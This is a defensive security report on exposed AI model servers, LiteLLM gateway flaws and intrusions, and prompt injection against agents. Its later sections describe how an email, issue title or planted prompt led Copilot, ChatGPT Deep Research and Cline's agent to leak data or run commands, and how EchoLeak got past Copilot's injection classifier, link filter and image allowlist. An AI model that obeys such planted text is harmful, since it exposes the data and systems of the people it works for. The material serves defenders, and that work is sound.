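| Open WebUI | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Open WebUI has user accounts built in and Ollama has none, so the table supports LeakIX's argument about defaults. The sample isn't representative, though, because Marr found the servers by searching public logs of website certificates for names such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.", which misses servers that have only an IP address.

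Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that a September 2026 scan by researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server returns anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open. An application like Open WebUI sends its login page to everyone who connects, so this kind of test would probably record it as having no gate.

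### Why Ollama counts differ so much

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 300,000. The lowest comes from Cisco's Talos group, which used Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. Tailscale reports that Talos found most of the servers within ten minutes and that about 20% were serving models. The rest had no models available but still accepted uploads from strangers. A comparison of Shodan and Censys data on longform.social gives one of the more careful estimates for a single date.

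| Ollama servers | When | What the number covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | September 2025 | Talos's Shodan search | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* |
| 12,269 | Early 2026 | Servers confirmed to have no login | LeakIX |
| Over 25,000 | April 2026 | The same Shodan search, repeated | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* |
| 25,000–30,000 | 11 May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | longform.social |
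| 175,108 | 293 days of scanning | Every server seen at least once | SentinelLABS |
| About 300,000 | May 2026 | Cyera's estimate | Cyera |

Some of the difference in server counts comes from fingerprints, the rules a scanner uses to recognise a product. When Talos's Shodan search was repeated in April, it returned 22 times as many servers as Talos had found seven months earlier, and the author who repeated it attributes part of the increase to better fingerprints. Counts also depend on which ports are scanned. About 80% of the Ollama servers that Shodan identified used the program's standard port, so a scan of that port alone would miss about a fifth of them.

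The length of the study explains most of the gap between 30,000 and 175,000 servers. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, counted every server it saw over 293 days, including the 36% it saw only once. About 23,000 servers (13%) appeared more than a hundred times, a number close to the single-date estimates. Many of the servers were on home internet connections, whose addresses often change, so the total may count some computers more than once.

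Honeypots also inflate the counts, because a good decoy looks like a real server to a scanner. Nobody has published a reliable figure for their share of the counts. In August 2026, Censys removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems after deciding they were probably not real devices.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 is about ten times the single-day estimates, and no other measurement supports it. On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is that 25,000 to 30,000 Ollama servers were visible on an ordinary day in spring 2026, and at least roughly 12,000 of them had no login.

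### From scanning to resale

LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's model access without permission. The security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024 for attacks that used stolen cloud credentials to run victims' paid models. Sysdig put the victim's worst-case cost at $46,000 a day (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). An open server makes the theft easier because the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential.

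Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe an organised version of this trade. Their honeypots at Pillar Security imitated exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about 40 days from December 2025. Bots first search the internet for model servers and MCP servers and list them. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a reseller test these servers. They try placeholder keys and check which models are available and how good the answers are. The reseller's website then offers access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price, payable by PayPal or cryptocurrency.

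Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers, not just this operation. By late January, a separate campaign against MCP servers accounted for 60% of the traffic. They leave open whether the reseller runs the bots or reads the results that public scanners publish. In either case, a company that checks its addresses once a quarter will find an open server long after the resellers do.

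On 12 June 2026 Sysdig's researchers observed another use for stolen model access. Someone had connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server and used the model to make the decisions at each stage, from identifying a target's software to searching captured files for passwords. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could read how it worked. Its requests named seven models, including three commercial ones that Ollama doesn't supply, which suggests the operator had swapped a paid service for a free one.

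All the targets were on private practice networks, and the operator was still adding features. Clark allows that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, but taking the computing power was illegal regardless. The server's owner would have noticed at most heavier use and an open port. The requests contained the instructions, but Ollama doesn't log requests by default, and someone who accidentally left a server open is unlikely to read its logs.

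### A file-reading bug that exposed other users' secrets

Exposure can make an ordinary programming error much more serious, as with the flaw CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama. Ollama can build a model from a file that a user uploads. The file lists the size of each block of weights, and versions before 0.17.1 did not check that size against the actual data. If the listed size was much larger, Ollama read past the data into neighbouring memory and saved the contents in the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's normal publishing function to send the model to their own server.

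According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker could find API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations in that memory. Developers often connect coding agents to Ollama, so the agents' tool results, such as the contents of source files, also pass through it.

On a computer with one user, the bug would hardly matter, since the only person able to upload a file already has access to everything in memory. On a shared office server, it lets one employee read what others have typed. On a server open to the internet, it lets anyone do so, because the server requires no login.

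Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, but the flaw didn't get a CVE until 28 April and became public on 5 May, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). For 62 days, teams that patched by CVE had no entry to act on, while anyone could compare the old and new code and look for the error. During that time, outsiders couldn't exploit the bug on a server with a private address, even if its owner hadn't updated it. Cyera advises owners of servers that were on the internet to assume that the keys in memory are compromised and replace them.

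### Controls in order of effect

A private address is the most effective protection for a model server. If only one machine uses the model, Ollama can go back to accepting connections from that machine alone. A team can share an internal address and connect through the company's private network. A private address prevents anonymous use and resale, copying of models, and direct attacks from the internet, including those that use unpublished flaws. It does not stop an attacker who already controls a laptop on the same network. A customer chatbot has to be public, but the model server behind it usually doesn't, because only the chatbot application needs to connect to it. Elastic has a ready-made alert, *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, for cases where someone later undoes the setting.

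People who can't use the private network need a login proxy. It should allow only the few paths that users need, as vLLM's developers recommend. This blocks the paths that vLLM's own key doesn't protect. If the proxy let logged-in users chat but not create or publish models, it would also have stopped them from exploiting the Ollama memory leak. Someone with a stolen key can still get through the proxy, and the proxy software can have flaws too, as LiteLLM did.

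Giving each user a separate key and quota limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. It also lets the company identify whose key was stolen and cancel it without interrupting other users. The quota should count the text produced as well as the number of requests. By default, a user can ask vLLM for up to 16,384 separate answers in one request, and its developers suggest a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services. Quotas do little to prevent data theft, since a few requests may be enough to get the data.

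Patching comes fourth because it removes only known flaws, and a fully updated Ollama server without a login still accepts requests from anyone. Exposed servers still need patches quickly. In May 2026 the security company Striga published two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater. On Windows, the updater didn't check that an update was genuine before installing it. The Hacker News reported that the flaws were still unpatched and that users should turn off automatic updates in the meantime. Users who do so have to install new versions by hand.

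Egress controls limit what a system may send out, to where and how fast. A model server needs few outgoing connections, perhaps only to download models. Blocking the rest would have prevented attackers from sending the leaked memory to their own servers, and it also stops them from using the server to contact other machines. It doesn't stop LLMjacking, because the answers return over the connection the caller opened.

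Usage alerts come last because they only detect attacks that are already under way. Clark recommends watching for unusual request volumes, and Cohen and Fogel suggest alerts for placeholder keys and for any single address that tries several AI products in a row. The proxy has to keep logs for these alerts to work. They would probably catch a reseller who sends heavy traffic through one server, but could easily miss one who spreads light traffic across many servers.

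## Gateways and workflow servers that hold many keys

An attacker who takes over a model server gets its hardware and whatever passes through its memory. An AI gateway such as LiteLLM has much more to steal, because it can hold API keys for model providers, its own master key and a database of the keys it has issued to teams. The machine it runs on often also has a cloud role, a set of permissions that lets programs on the machine use the company's storage or databases without a password.

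LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to figures from the cloud security company Wiz cited in *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026). Clark (2026) points out in *CVE-2026-42208* that one record in its database often contains an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and an Amazon cloud credential. By default, LiteLLM accepts the keys it issues from any IP address, so a thief can use them from anywhere.

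An attacker who controls a gateway can also attack its users, because every answer from a model passes through it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates that the attacker can insert tool calls into the answers a coding agent receives. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the researchers gained control of a developer's machine in the demonstration after the developer typed only "hello".

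Workflow servers are similar. They hold credentials for the services they connect to, and running other people's instructions is what they are for.

### Three intrusions

In August 2026 Microsoft described three intrusions it had investigated, into a LiteLLM gateway, a document-search system called RAGFlow and a workflow server called Kestra.

Microsoft has high confidence that the LiteLLM attacker probably came in through the exposed gateway. It finds the activity consistent with two flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710, which together let a stranger run programs. The attacker's first code ran inside the gateway's process and read its environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. Operators often use these to pass secrets, and here they included provider keys, the master key and the connection string for the gateway's database, which contains its address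 and a login. The code sent what it found to the attacker, with three ways of doing so in case one failed or a firewall blocked it.

The attacker then downloaded a second program whose name resembled that of an ordinary Linux service. The program checked its privileges and whether anyone else was already mining cryptocurrency on the machine. It deleted rival miners' scheduled jobs and tuned the processor for mining.

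The attacker then used the stolen connection string to log in to the database and copy the records of models and issued keys, sending them out in small pieces. Finally, the attacker added an SSH key to a service account to allow remote login, and set the malicious programs to restart themselves. The attacker no longer needed the original flaw, so patching it alone would not have removed the attacker.

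The RAGFlow attacker was after provider keys that tenants had not yet entered. Each tenant, a customer or department sharing the RAGFlow installation, can enter its own. Microsoft again has high confidence that the attacker probably came in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, allowed them to run code. The first sign was the server fetching a web address the attacker had supplied. Several days later, the attacker was running code in the same service.

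That code found the part of RAGFlow that saves provider settings and wrapped it in a hook, extra code that runs whenever the original runs. Each time a user added or changed a key, the hook sent the attacker a copy with the provider and model name. It suppressed its errors so that saving still worked if the theft failed. The attacker also changed RAGFlow's start-up code to load the hook every time the service started.

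In its account of the Kestra case, Microsoft says with high confidence that the attacker probably used CVE-2026-49869, which lets someone without credentials bypass the login. Its summary of the three cases is more cautious and mentions the flaw only as relevant context. An attacker who gets past the login needs no further flaw to run a script, because Kestra lets anyone who can create a workflow do so.

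The attacker's workflow opened two shells, programs that run system commands, in quick succession. It used the second to reach the container software's control socket and read the environment variables of neighbouring containers. It then installed a miner. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own key-value store, which workflows normally use to share small values. An investigator looking for suspicious files could easily miss the data there.

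Microsoft says the attackers had the same objectives in all three cases, including making money from the hardware. Its evidence only partly supports this, because it found no miner on the RAGFlow server. Microsoft also doesn't say how many victims there were, so the cases show what attackers can do with such servers but not how often they do it.

### Attacks on decoy gateways

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider set of attackers. Wiz ran honeypots for LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow, Flowise, LangChain, the database ChromaDB and other AI software, and recorded the attacks on them. Attackers used blind prompt injection against agent frameworks. They also exploited two LiteLLM flaws and, once inside, adapted their tools to the gateway.

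Intruders on an ordinary web server usually look for password files and SSH keys, but those on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys looked in the folders where LiteLLM keeps its configuration and tried to get the master key using its name in LiteLLM's code. This shows that somebody had studied the program. The attempt to get the key may well have failed. Wiz describes it as reading the key from the running gateway's memory, but the command Wiz published starts a new Python process, which normally can't see another process's memory.

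In the same sessions, the attackers checked which models they could reach. If a decoy accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's installation guides, they asked the model behind it only for its name. According to Wiz, attackers use the name to decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the gateway for free model access, or move on.

One attacker installed a miner through the LiteLLM feature that tests the connection to a new MCP server. The malicious code returned the reply a working MCP server would give, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the folder it had used while the miner kept running, which left little on the disk to find.

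Wiz's study gives no attack counts, so it can't show which of these methods is common. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* gives counts from another company's honeypots. They received nearly 10,000 attack attempts, almost 3,000 of which tried to make LiteLLM send out its own keys. LiteLLM has a feature that tests the connection to a model provider, and a caller could name the address to test. If the address belonged to the attacker, the gateway would send its master key and provider keys there. The attempts came from just over 20 source addresses, so the total reflects a few persistent sources and is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

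Both companies sell protection for AI systems and use these studies to promote it. Honeypots also attract whoever scans the whole internet, so an attacker who picks one company and works slowly would rarely appear in them.

### How the LiteLLM flaws work

The two flaws in Microsoft's first case are harmful mainly when used together. An MCP server can be a local process, so testing one means starting a program. With CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM's test feature started any program the caller named without checking it. The feature required a login, so only people with a key could exploit this. CVE-2026-48710 is a flaw in Starlette, a library that handles web requests. It involves the part of a request that names the site the caller wants, and in some configurations it lets a caller bypass LiteLLM's login. Together, the flaws let someone without a key run any program on the gateway. According to Wiz,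 outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that use both flaws, and any other product that tests MCP settings by starting a program could have the same weakness.

CVE-2026-59822 arises because LiteLLM's MCP feature accepts two kinds of login on one path. Users can present either a LiteLLM key or a token from another service, such as GitHub, and LiteLLM forwards such a token to that service to check. The code first tried the token as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it assumed the token was meant for the other service and let the caller in with an empty identity. A meaningless token failed the key check just as a genuine GitHub token did, so it also let the caller in.

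The bypass gives access only to MCP servers that the owner has opened to every key, and it doesn't make the caller an administrator. The harm depends on those servers' tools. If one tool queries a customer database, the caller can query it too.

LiteLLM fixed this flaw in April 2026. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), Wiz saw the first attack on 7 July, a day before the CVE was published, and CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 2 September. A team that waited for the KEV listing before patching would have patched at least eight weeks after the first attack.

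CVE-2026-42208 is a SQL injection flaw in how LiteLLM checks each caller's key against its database. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the affected versions put the key into the text of the query instead of passing it separately. An attacker could therefore send a "key" containing database instructions. The attacker needs no account because the lookup happens before LiteLLM decides whether to admit the caller.

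LiteLLM published a notice of this flaw on 20 April 2026, and GitHub's global advisory database indexed it on 24 April. Clark's team at Sysdig recorded the first attack 36 hours after the indexing, so anyone watching LiteLLM's own notices had more than five days' warning. OSV did not list the flaw until 8 May, twelve days after the attack.

The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold issued keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings, and knew the unusual capitalisation of one table's name. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's database design or had help from a language model. He saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a working key.

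| Flaw | What an attacker needs first | What it gives them | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the gateway | Contents of the database, including keys | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A login, or CVE-2026-48710 to get past it | Any program on the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | A connection to the gateway | MCP tools that are open to every key | 1.84.0 |
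| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator rights | Any program on the gateway | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | A connection to the gateway | Files on the gateway | 1.103.10 |

The last of these became public on 6 December 2026. OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and reports no known attacks so far. Versions 1.104, 1.105 and 1.106 each have their own fix. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommended version 1.84.0 or later, but 1.84.0 is now far too old.

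The severity scores are inconsistent in how they count damage to other systems. CVSS 4.0 rates this damage separately from damage to the flawed system itself. OSV's entry for the SQL injection rates damage to other systems as none, although the database contains keys to them. For the December flaw, which also exposes data on the gateway, the ratings for damage to other systems are all high.

Other flaws can be exploited only by someone with an account. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes CVE-2026-35029, which let read-only users change the gateway's settings and use them to read its files. Obsidian Security found three flaws that together let a default low-privilege user become an administrator and run programs. These flaws are serious for a company that gives every employee a gateway account, because an attacker could then exploit them with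 one stolen password, even if the gateway is on a private network.

So many flaws in one year partly reflect how many researchers have examined LiteLLM. They don't show that a less popular gateway is safer.

In October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. Its developers worry that an attacker with an AI agent can work out a flaw from a public patch before most users have upgraded. The July attack on the MCP login fits this concern, as it came ten weeks after the fix but before the CVE. Users without access to the registry will run the flawed version for longer, though fewer attackers should know about the flaw during that time.

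### What the master key opens

Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key. According to Expert Insights, 191 of these required no login at all. The other 103 checked for a key but accepted the default one, which is in the public documentation.

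The master key makes its holder a LiteLLM administrator, who can run programs on the gateway by registering a local MCP server, which the gateway then starts. The Hacker News describes this as a design trade-off, not a bug, and notes that the patches don't change it. Before version 1.82.0, administrators could also run code through custom guardrails, which are checks that the gateway applies to prompts and answers. LiteLLM ran a custom guardrail's code as soon as someone registered it, without the restrictions that applied when testing one.

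Administrators can also create routes that forward requests to any address, including the cloud metadata service described earlier. Wiz found that an attacker could use such a route to obtain the credentials of the machine's cloud role, even where the owner had switched on Amazon's protected version. That version requires a special header in each request, but LiteLLM forwards headers. Wiz considers the feature working as intended where administrators are trusted, and LiteLLM has not changed it, so there is no patch.

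A company should therefore treat the master key like the administrator password of a server with access to its cloud account. Developers who only need to call a model should never have the master key.

### Which control would have stopped which stage

Most of the following controls come from Microsoft, Wiz and Clark. The assessments of what each control would have stopped are inferences from the accounts of the attacks.

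| Control | Stage it would have stopped or limited | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| No public address for the gateway or its management pages | Entry, in all three of Microsoft's cases | An attacker already on the internal network |
| Login on every route, checked by a separate proxy | Entry by strangers through flaws in the product's own login | A stolen login |
| Separate keys with spending limits | Unlimited use of one stolen team key | Provider keys, which work without the gateway |
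| Managed secret store | Theft of provider keys from environment variables | Code that runs as the gateway and requests the keys |
| Narrow cloud and database rights | Movement from the gateway to unrelated systems | Theft of the gateway's own records |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Sending out keys, downloading miners | Data hidden in the product's own storage |
| Alert when the service starts a shell | Mining and persistence, if someone responds quickly | Code that stays inside the service's process |
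| Replacement of every key | Later use of stolen keys | A hook that captures the new ones |

Microsoft advises against putting management interfaces on the internet. For LiteLLM this is not enough, because an attacker could reach CVE-2026-42208 through the same path that applications use to send prompts. Clark gives better advice, which is to restrict the whole gateway to an internal network or place it behind a proxy that requires the caller and the server to prove their identities to each other. The proxy checks callers with its own code, so a mistake in LiteLLM's login no longer lets strangers in. This matters more for a gateway than for most servers, because two of the flaws above are in the gateway's login code.

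Spending limits on team keys also don't stop attackers who have the provider's key, because they can send requests directly to the provider, and the gateway neither counts nor logs those requests. A company should set a limit in its account with each provider too, and check the bill for requests from unfamiliar addresses.

A managed secret store keeps keys encrypted and gives them only to approved programs. It would have kept the provider keys out of the environment variables that the LiteLLM attacker read first. But the gateway has to fetch the keys to work, so an attacker running code as the gateway can request them too. The store still slows theft, records who requested which keys and makes it much easier to replace them afterwards.

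Limiting database rights has the same problem. Microsoft recommends restricting the gateway's account to the tables it needs and making the database unreachable from outside. Neither measure would have stopped the attacker in the LiteLLM case from copying issued keys, because the attacker worked from the gateway and wanted the tables it uses. Narrow rights would still have protected any other databases on the same server.

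Egress control suits gateways unusually well because a gateway only has to connect to a short list of model providers, its database and perhaps a few tools. The company can block all other outbound connections. That would have stopped the attacks Zenity counted, in which the gateway sends its own keys to an attacker's address. In the LiteLLM intrusion, it would probably have blocked the theft of the environment variables and the download of the second program, despite the attacker's three methods. But the company would also have had to filter DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because attackers can hide small amounts of data in those lookups.

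An alert for new shells works on a gateway because a gateway has little reason to start a shell. Microsoft found this to be the earliest useful sign in the LiteLLM case, and Wiz notes that it works whichever flaw the attacker used. The alert is less helpful for Kestra, which starts shells as part of its normal work, but a team could look for a shell that also uses the container control socket or connects to an unknown address. In the RAGFlow case, the server's request to the attacker's address started no new process, so only a network alert would have caught it, giving the company several days to react.

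Microsoft and Wiz both sell software that raises such alerts, and they list their own products after the advice. Their interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and CISA has independently confirmed that attackers use two of the flaws by listing them in its KEV catalog. But a private address and a login proxy act earlier in the attack than alerts do, and a company can set up both without buying either firm's tools.

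### Replacing the keys

After a compromise, the company should replace every key the gateway could have read, even without evidence of theft. Clark recommends this for any gateway that was exposed to the internet while running a version vulnerable to the SQL injection. The secrets to replace include provider keys, the master key, all issued keys and the database password. The company should also replace the credentials of the cloud role and of any connected tools.

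*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker used a leaked key that LiteLLM's developers had failed to cancel. In May 2026, somebody accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to the developers' agent platform, a separate tool for running coding agents. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key was left out and stayed valid. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The platform held a token belonging to the owner of the developers' GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of all their repositories and eventually led to a poisoned LiteLLM release. On the other systems they reached, the attacker mainly looked for keys to model providers.

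The company can cancel the stolen keys at once, but it should not enter new ones on the old server. In the RAGFlow case, the hook would have sent each replacement key to the attacker as soon as an administrator saved it. After canceling the old keys, the company should save the evidence, rebuild the server from a clean copy with the flaw fixed, and only then enter the new keys. Staff should also compare the list of issued keys with the teams that are supposed to have them, because an attacker with the master key may have issued some of them.

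Cancelling the keys first interrupts every application that uses the gateway. A company that can't accept this could keep a second, clean gateway ready, with provider keys that the first one never held.

### One gateway or many separate keys

A single breach of a gateway can expose every provider key it holds, which is a reason to consider going without one. But if each team keeps its own provider key, the company has no common record of who uses which model and no easy way to limit spending, and copies of the keys accumulate on laptops and in notebooks and code. With a gateway, teams hold only substitute keys, which the company can limit, trace and cancel in one place.

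Whether a gateway reduces expected losses depends on how likely an attacker is to take it over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten teams each hold a provider key, each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, and each leak causes a loss of 10 units. The expected yearly loss is 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5 units. With a gateway, the teams' substitute keys leak just as often, but a spending limit reduces the loss per leak to 1 unit, so the expected loss from leaks falls to 0.5 units. An attacker who takes over the gateway, however, gets all ten provider keys, causing a loss of 100 units. The gateway therefore reduces the total expected loss only if the chance of a takeover in a year is below 4.5%.

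If *q* is the gateway's yearly chance of compromise, the total is 0.5 + 100*q*, which is less than the 5 units for separate keys only if *q* is below 4.5%. The earlier ranking example assumed a 30% chance for a gateway on the internet and 5% for one on a private network. At those rates, the public gateway's total would be 30.5 units a year, about six times the total without a gateway. The private gateway's total would be 5.5, roughly the same as with separate keys.

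The company can lower the second figure by setting limits at the providers and replacing stolen keys quickly. If these measures halve the loss from a takeover to 50, the private gateway's total falls to 3, which is better than separate keys. The calculation leaves out the tools and cloud role, which make a takeover worse, and the value of having one log, which favours the gateway. It is too rough to settle a close case, but it is adequate for the public gateway, where the difference is large.

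Dividing the keys among several gateways limits how many an attacker can steal by breaching one. It doesn't reduce the expected loss much if all the gateways run the same software at public addresses, because an attacker can use the same flaw to breach them all. It helps more if the gateways differ in exposure. For example, a public chatbot could use a gateway that holds one low-limit key, with the valuable keys on another gateway that only internal applications can reach.

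Many companies have several gateways that they never planned to have. Clark observes that application teams often set up LiteLLM or similar software without a security review, sometimes with keys to production accounts, and that nobody monitors these gateways. Such a company could replace them with a central gateway on a private network, and should start by finding the existing ones and cancelling the keys they hold.

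## How outside text and open tool servers take over agents

An attacker can sometimes get a company's data without its keys, because an agent already has tools that use them. The attacker can get the model to request a tool by writing text that the agent will read. They can also connect to an MCP server that has no login and use its tools directly.

### How an email becomes a tool call

Suppose the retailer's support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. Like the mail-sorting assistant, it accepts no outside connections, but a stranger can still attack it with an email:

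1. The stranger writes to the support address. The mail server accepts the message, as it would from any customer.
2. The agent fetches the message over a connection that it opens itself.
3. The program around the model pastes the message into the prompt, after the company's instructions.
4. The model produces its output from the whole prompt. If the message contains a convincing instruction to send recent orders to an outside address, the model may write a request to do that.
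5. The program carries out the request. It can check that the request has the right format, but usually can't tell which sentence in the prompt led to it.
6. The order database accepts the query because it comes with the agent's credentials.

The logs show only the agent doing things it has permission to do.

Developers train models to put the company's instructions first, and many programs label outside text as untrusted. Both measures make attacks fail more often. But the label is just more text in the prompt, and no software enforces the priority the model learned. Support email also consists largely of requests that the agent should act on, such as changing a delivery address. The model has to judge which requests are proper from wording that the attacker chooses.

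Web pages and support tickets can take over agents in the same way, and the writer isn't always a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop.

Some agents save notes for later sessions, so an instruction can take effect long after the agent reads it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks, including poisoned memory, that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July, and traces all four to the same flaw.

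### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have documented one attack of this kind, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), from start to finish. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's records. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

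Copilot could read the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees could ask it questions, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

Copilot reads only the passages that seem relevant to a question, so it would rarely have retrieved a short email on a single subject. The researchers therefore planted one long email that repeated the same instructions under many headings employees might ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

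The email's instructions asked the reader to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. When an employee asked a question, Copilot combined the email, the conversation and the relevant internal documents in one prompt. The model followed the instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the sensitive information. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server without a click.

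Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers found a way around each.

| Safeguard | What it should have prevented | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for prompt injection | Malicious instructions reaching the model | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links from answers | Web addresses that carry data out | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
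| List of sites from which the page may load images | Contact with the attacker's server | A Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | Unnoticed use of the email | The email told its recipient not to mention it, for compliance reasons |

The attack could leak anything in the prompt, including earlier messages and the documents Copilot had retrieved. But the attacker couldn't easily pick a particular file, because the employee's question largely determined which documents Copilot retrieved.

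Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft has also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes block specific routes into and out of Copilot but do not fix the underlying weakness. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions another data theft attack on Copilot that August.

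Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning one that targets a live product. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that also allowed data theft through Copilot. Before it was fixed in July 2024, an email could make Copilot search the inbox and put the results into a link, but the attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

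A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and by early August the attack no longer worked.

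### From an issue title to a software release

A 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, ended with someone publishing an unauthorised version of the program. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added an agent to respond to new issues, which are bug reports and requests posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run system commands without approval.

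In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing this on a copy of the project. He wrote a title that looked like an error message and said the agent needed a helper package. The model installed the package in every test. Installing it ran a script that Khan had put inside, and the model had no chance to inspect the script first.

The agent had direct access to only one secret, a key for Anthropic's models. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker running code through the agent could force the genuine files out of the cache and substitute altered ones. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's nightly publishing tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases.

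Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer to repeated messages and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also tried to cancel its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the agent OpenClaw. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports an exposure of about eight hours and confirms that the Cline program itself was unchanged.

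About 4,000 downloads took place in that time, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may be lower than the title suggests, because one machine can download a package several times. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

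The evidence that the thief used Cline's agent is good but indirect. Khan found signs that the cache was tampered with from 31 January to 3 February, and he presumes that whoever published the altered version had exploited the same flaw. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before his announcement and used the method on Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after the announcement. The agent no longer existed by then, so the attacker must have used it earlier and then used the stolen token to publish the altered version on that date.

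### Attacks without a visible reply

Khan could watch the model work in his own copy of the project, but an outside attacker often can't see an agent's output because it goes to someone else or into an internal system. In blind prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction that makes the agent's machine contact a server they control, which confirms that the agent obeyed.

Wiz reports that attackers sent prompts to its decoys of LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, four programs used to build or run agents and automated workflows. The prompts were meant to make an agent run a system command that would look up a domain name belonging to the attacker. Each name contained a unique code, so the attacker could try many targets and know which one had responded.

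After a successful test, the attackers fetched further instructions from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. This kept the malicious code out of the application's logs and let them change it at any time. At the end of the successful sessions, the attackers installed cryptocurrency miners.

Wiz recorded which commands ran on the decoys but not the prompts the attacker gave the model. The prompt it printed is a reconstruction, based on the programs that started on the decoys and on published attack methods. Without the original prompts, it is hard to rule out that some commands came through an ordinary software flaw.

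Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server and saw an attacker steal the server's credentials and then try to misuse its agent. Blind injection is more worrying for agents that strangers can't reach directly, such as the mail-sorting assistant. An attacker could send the same test to thousands of addresses and return only to the companies whose agents contacted the attacker.

### MCP servers as a direct way in

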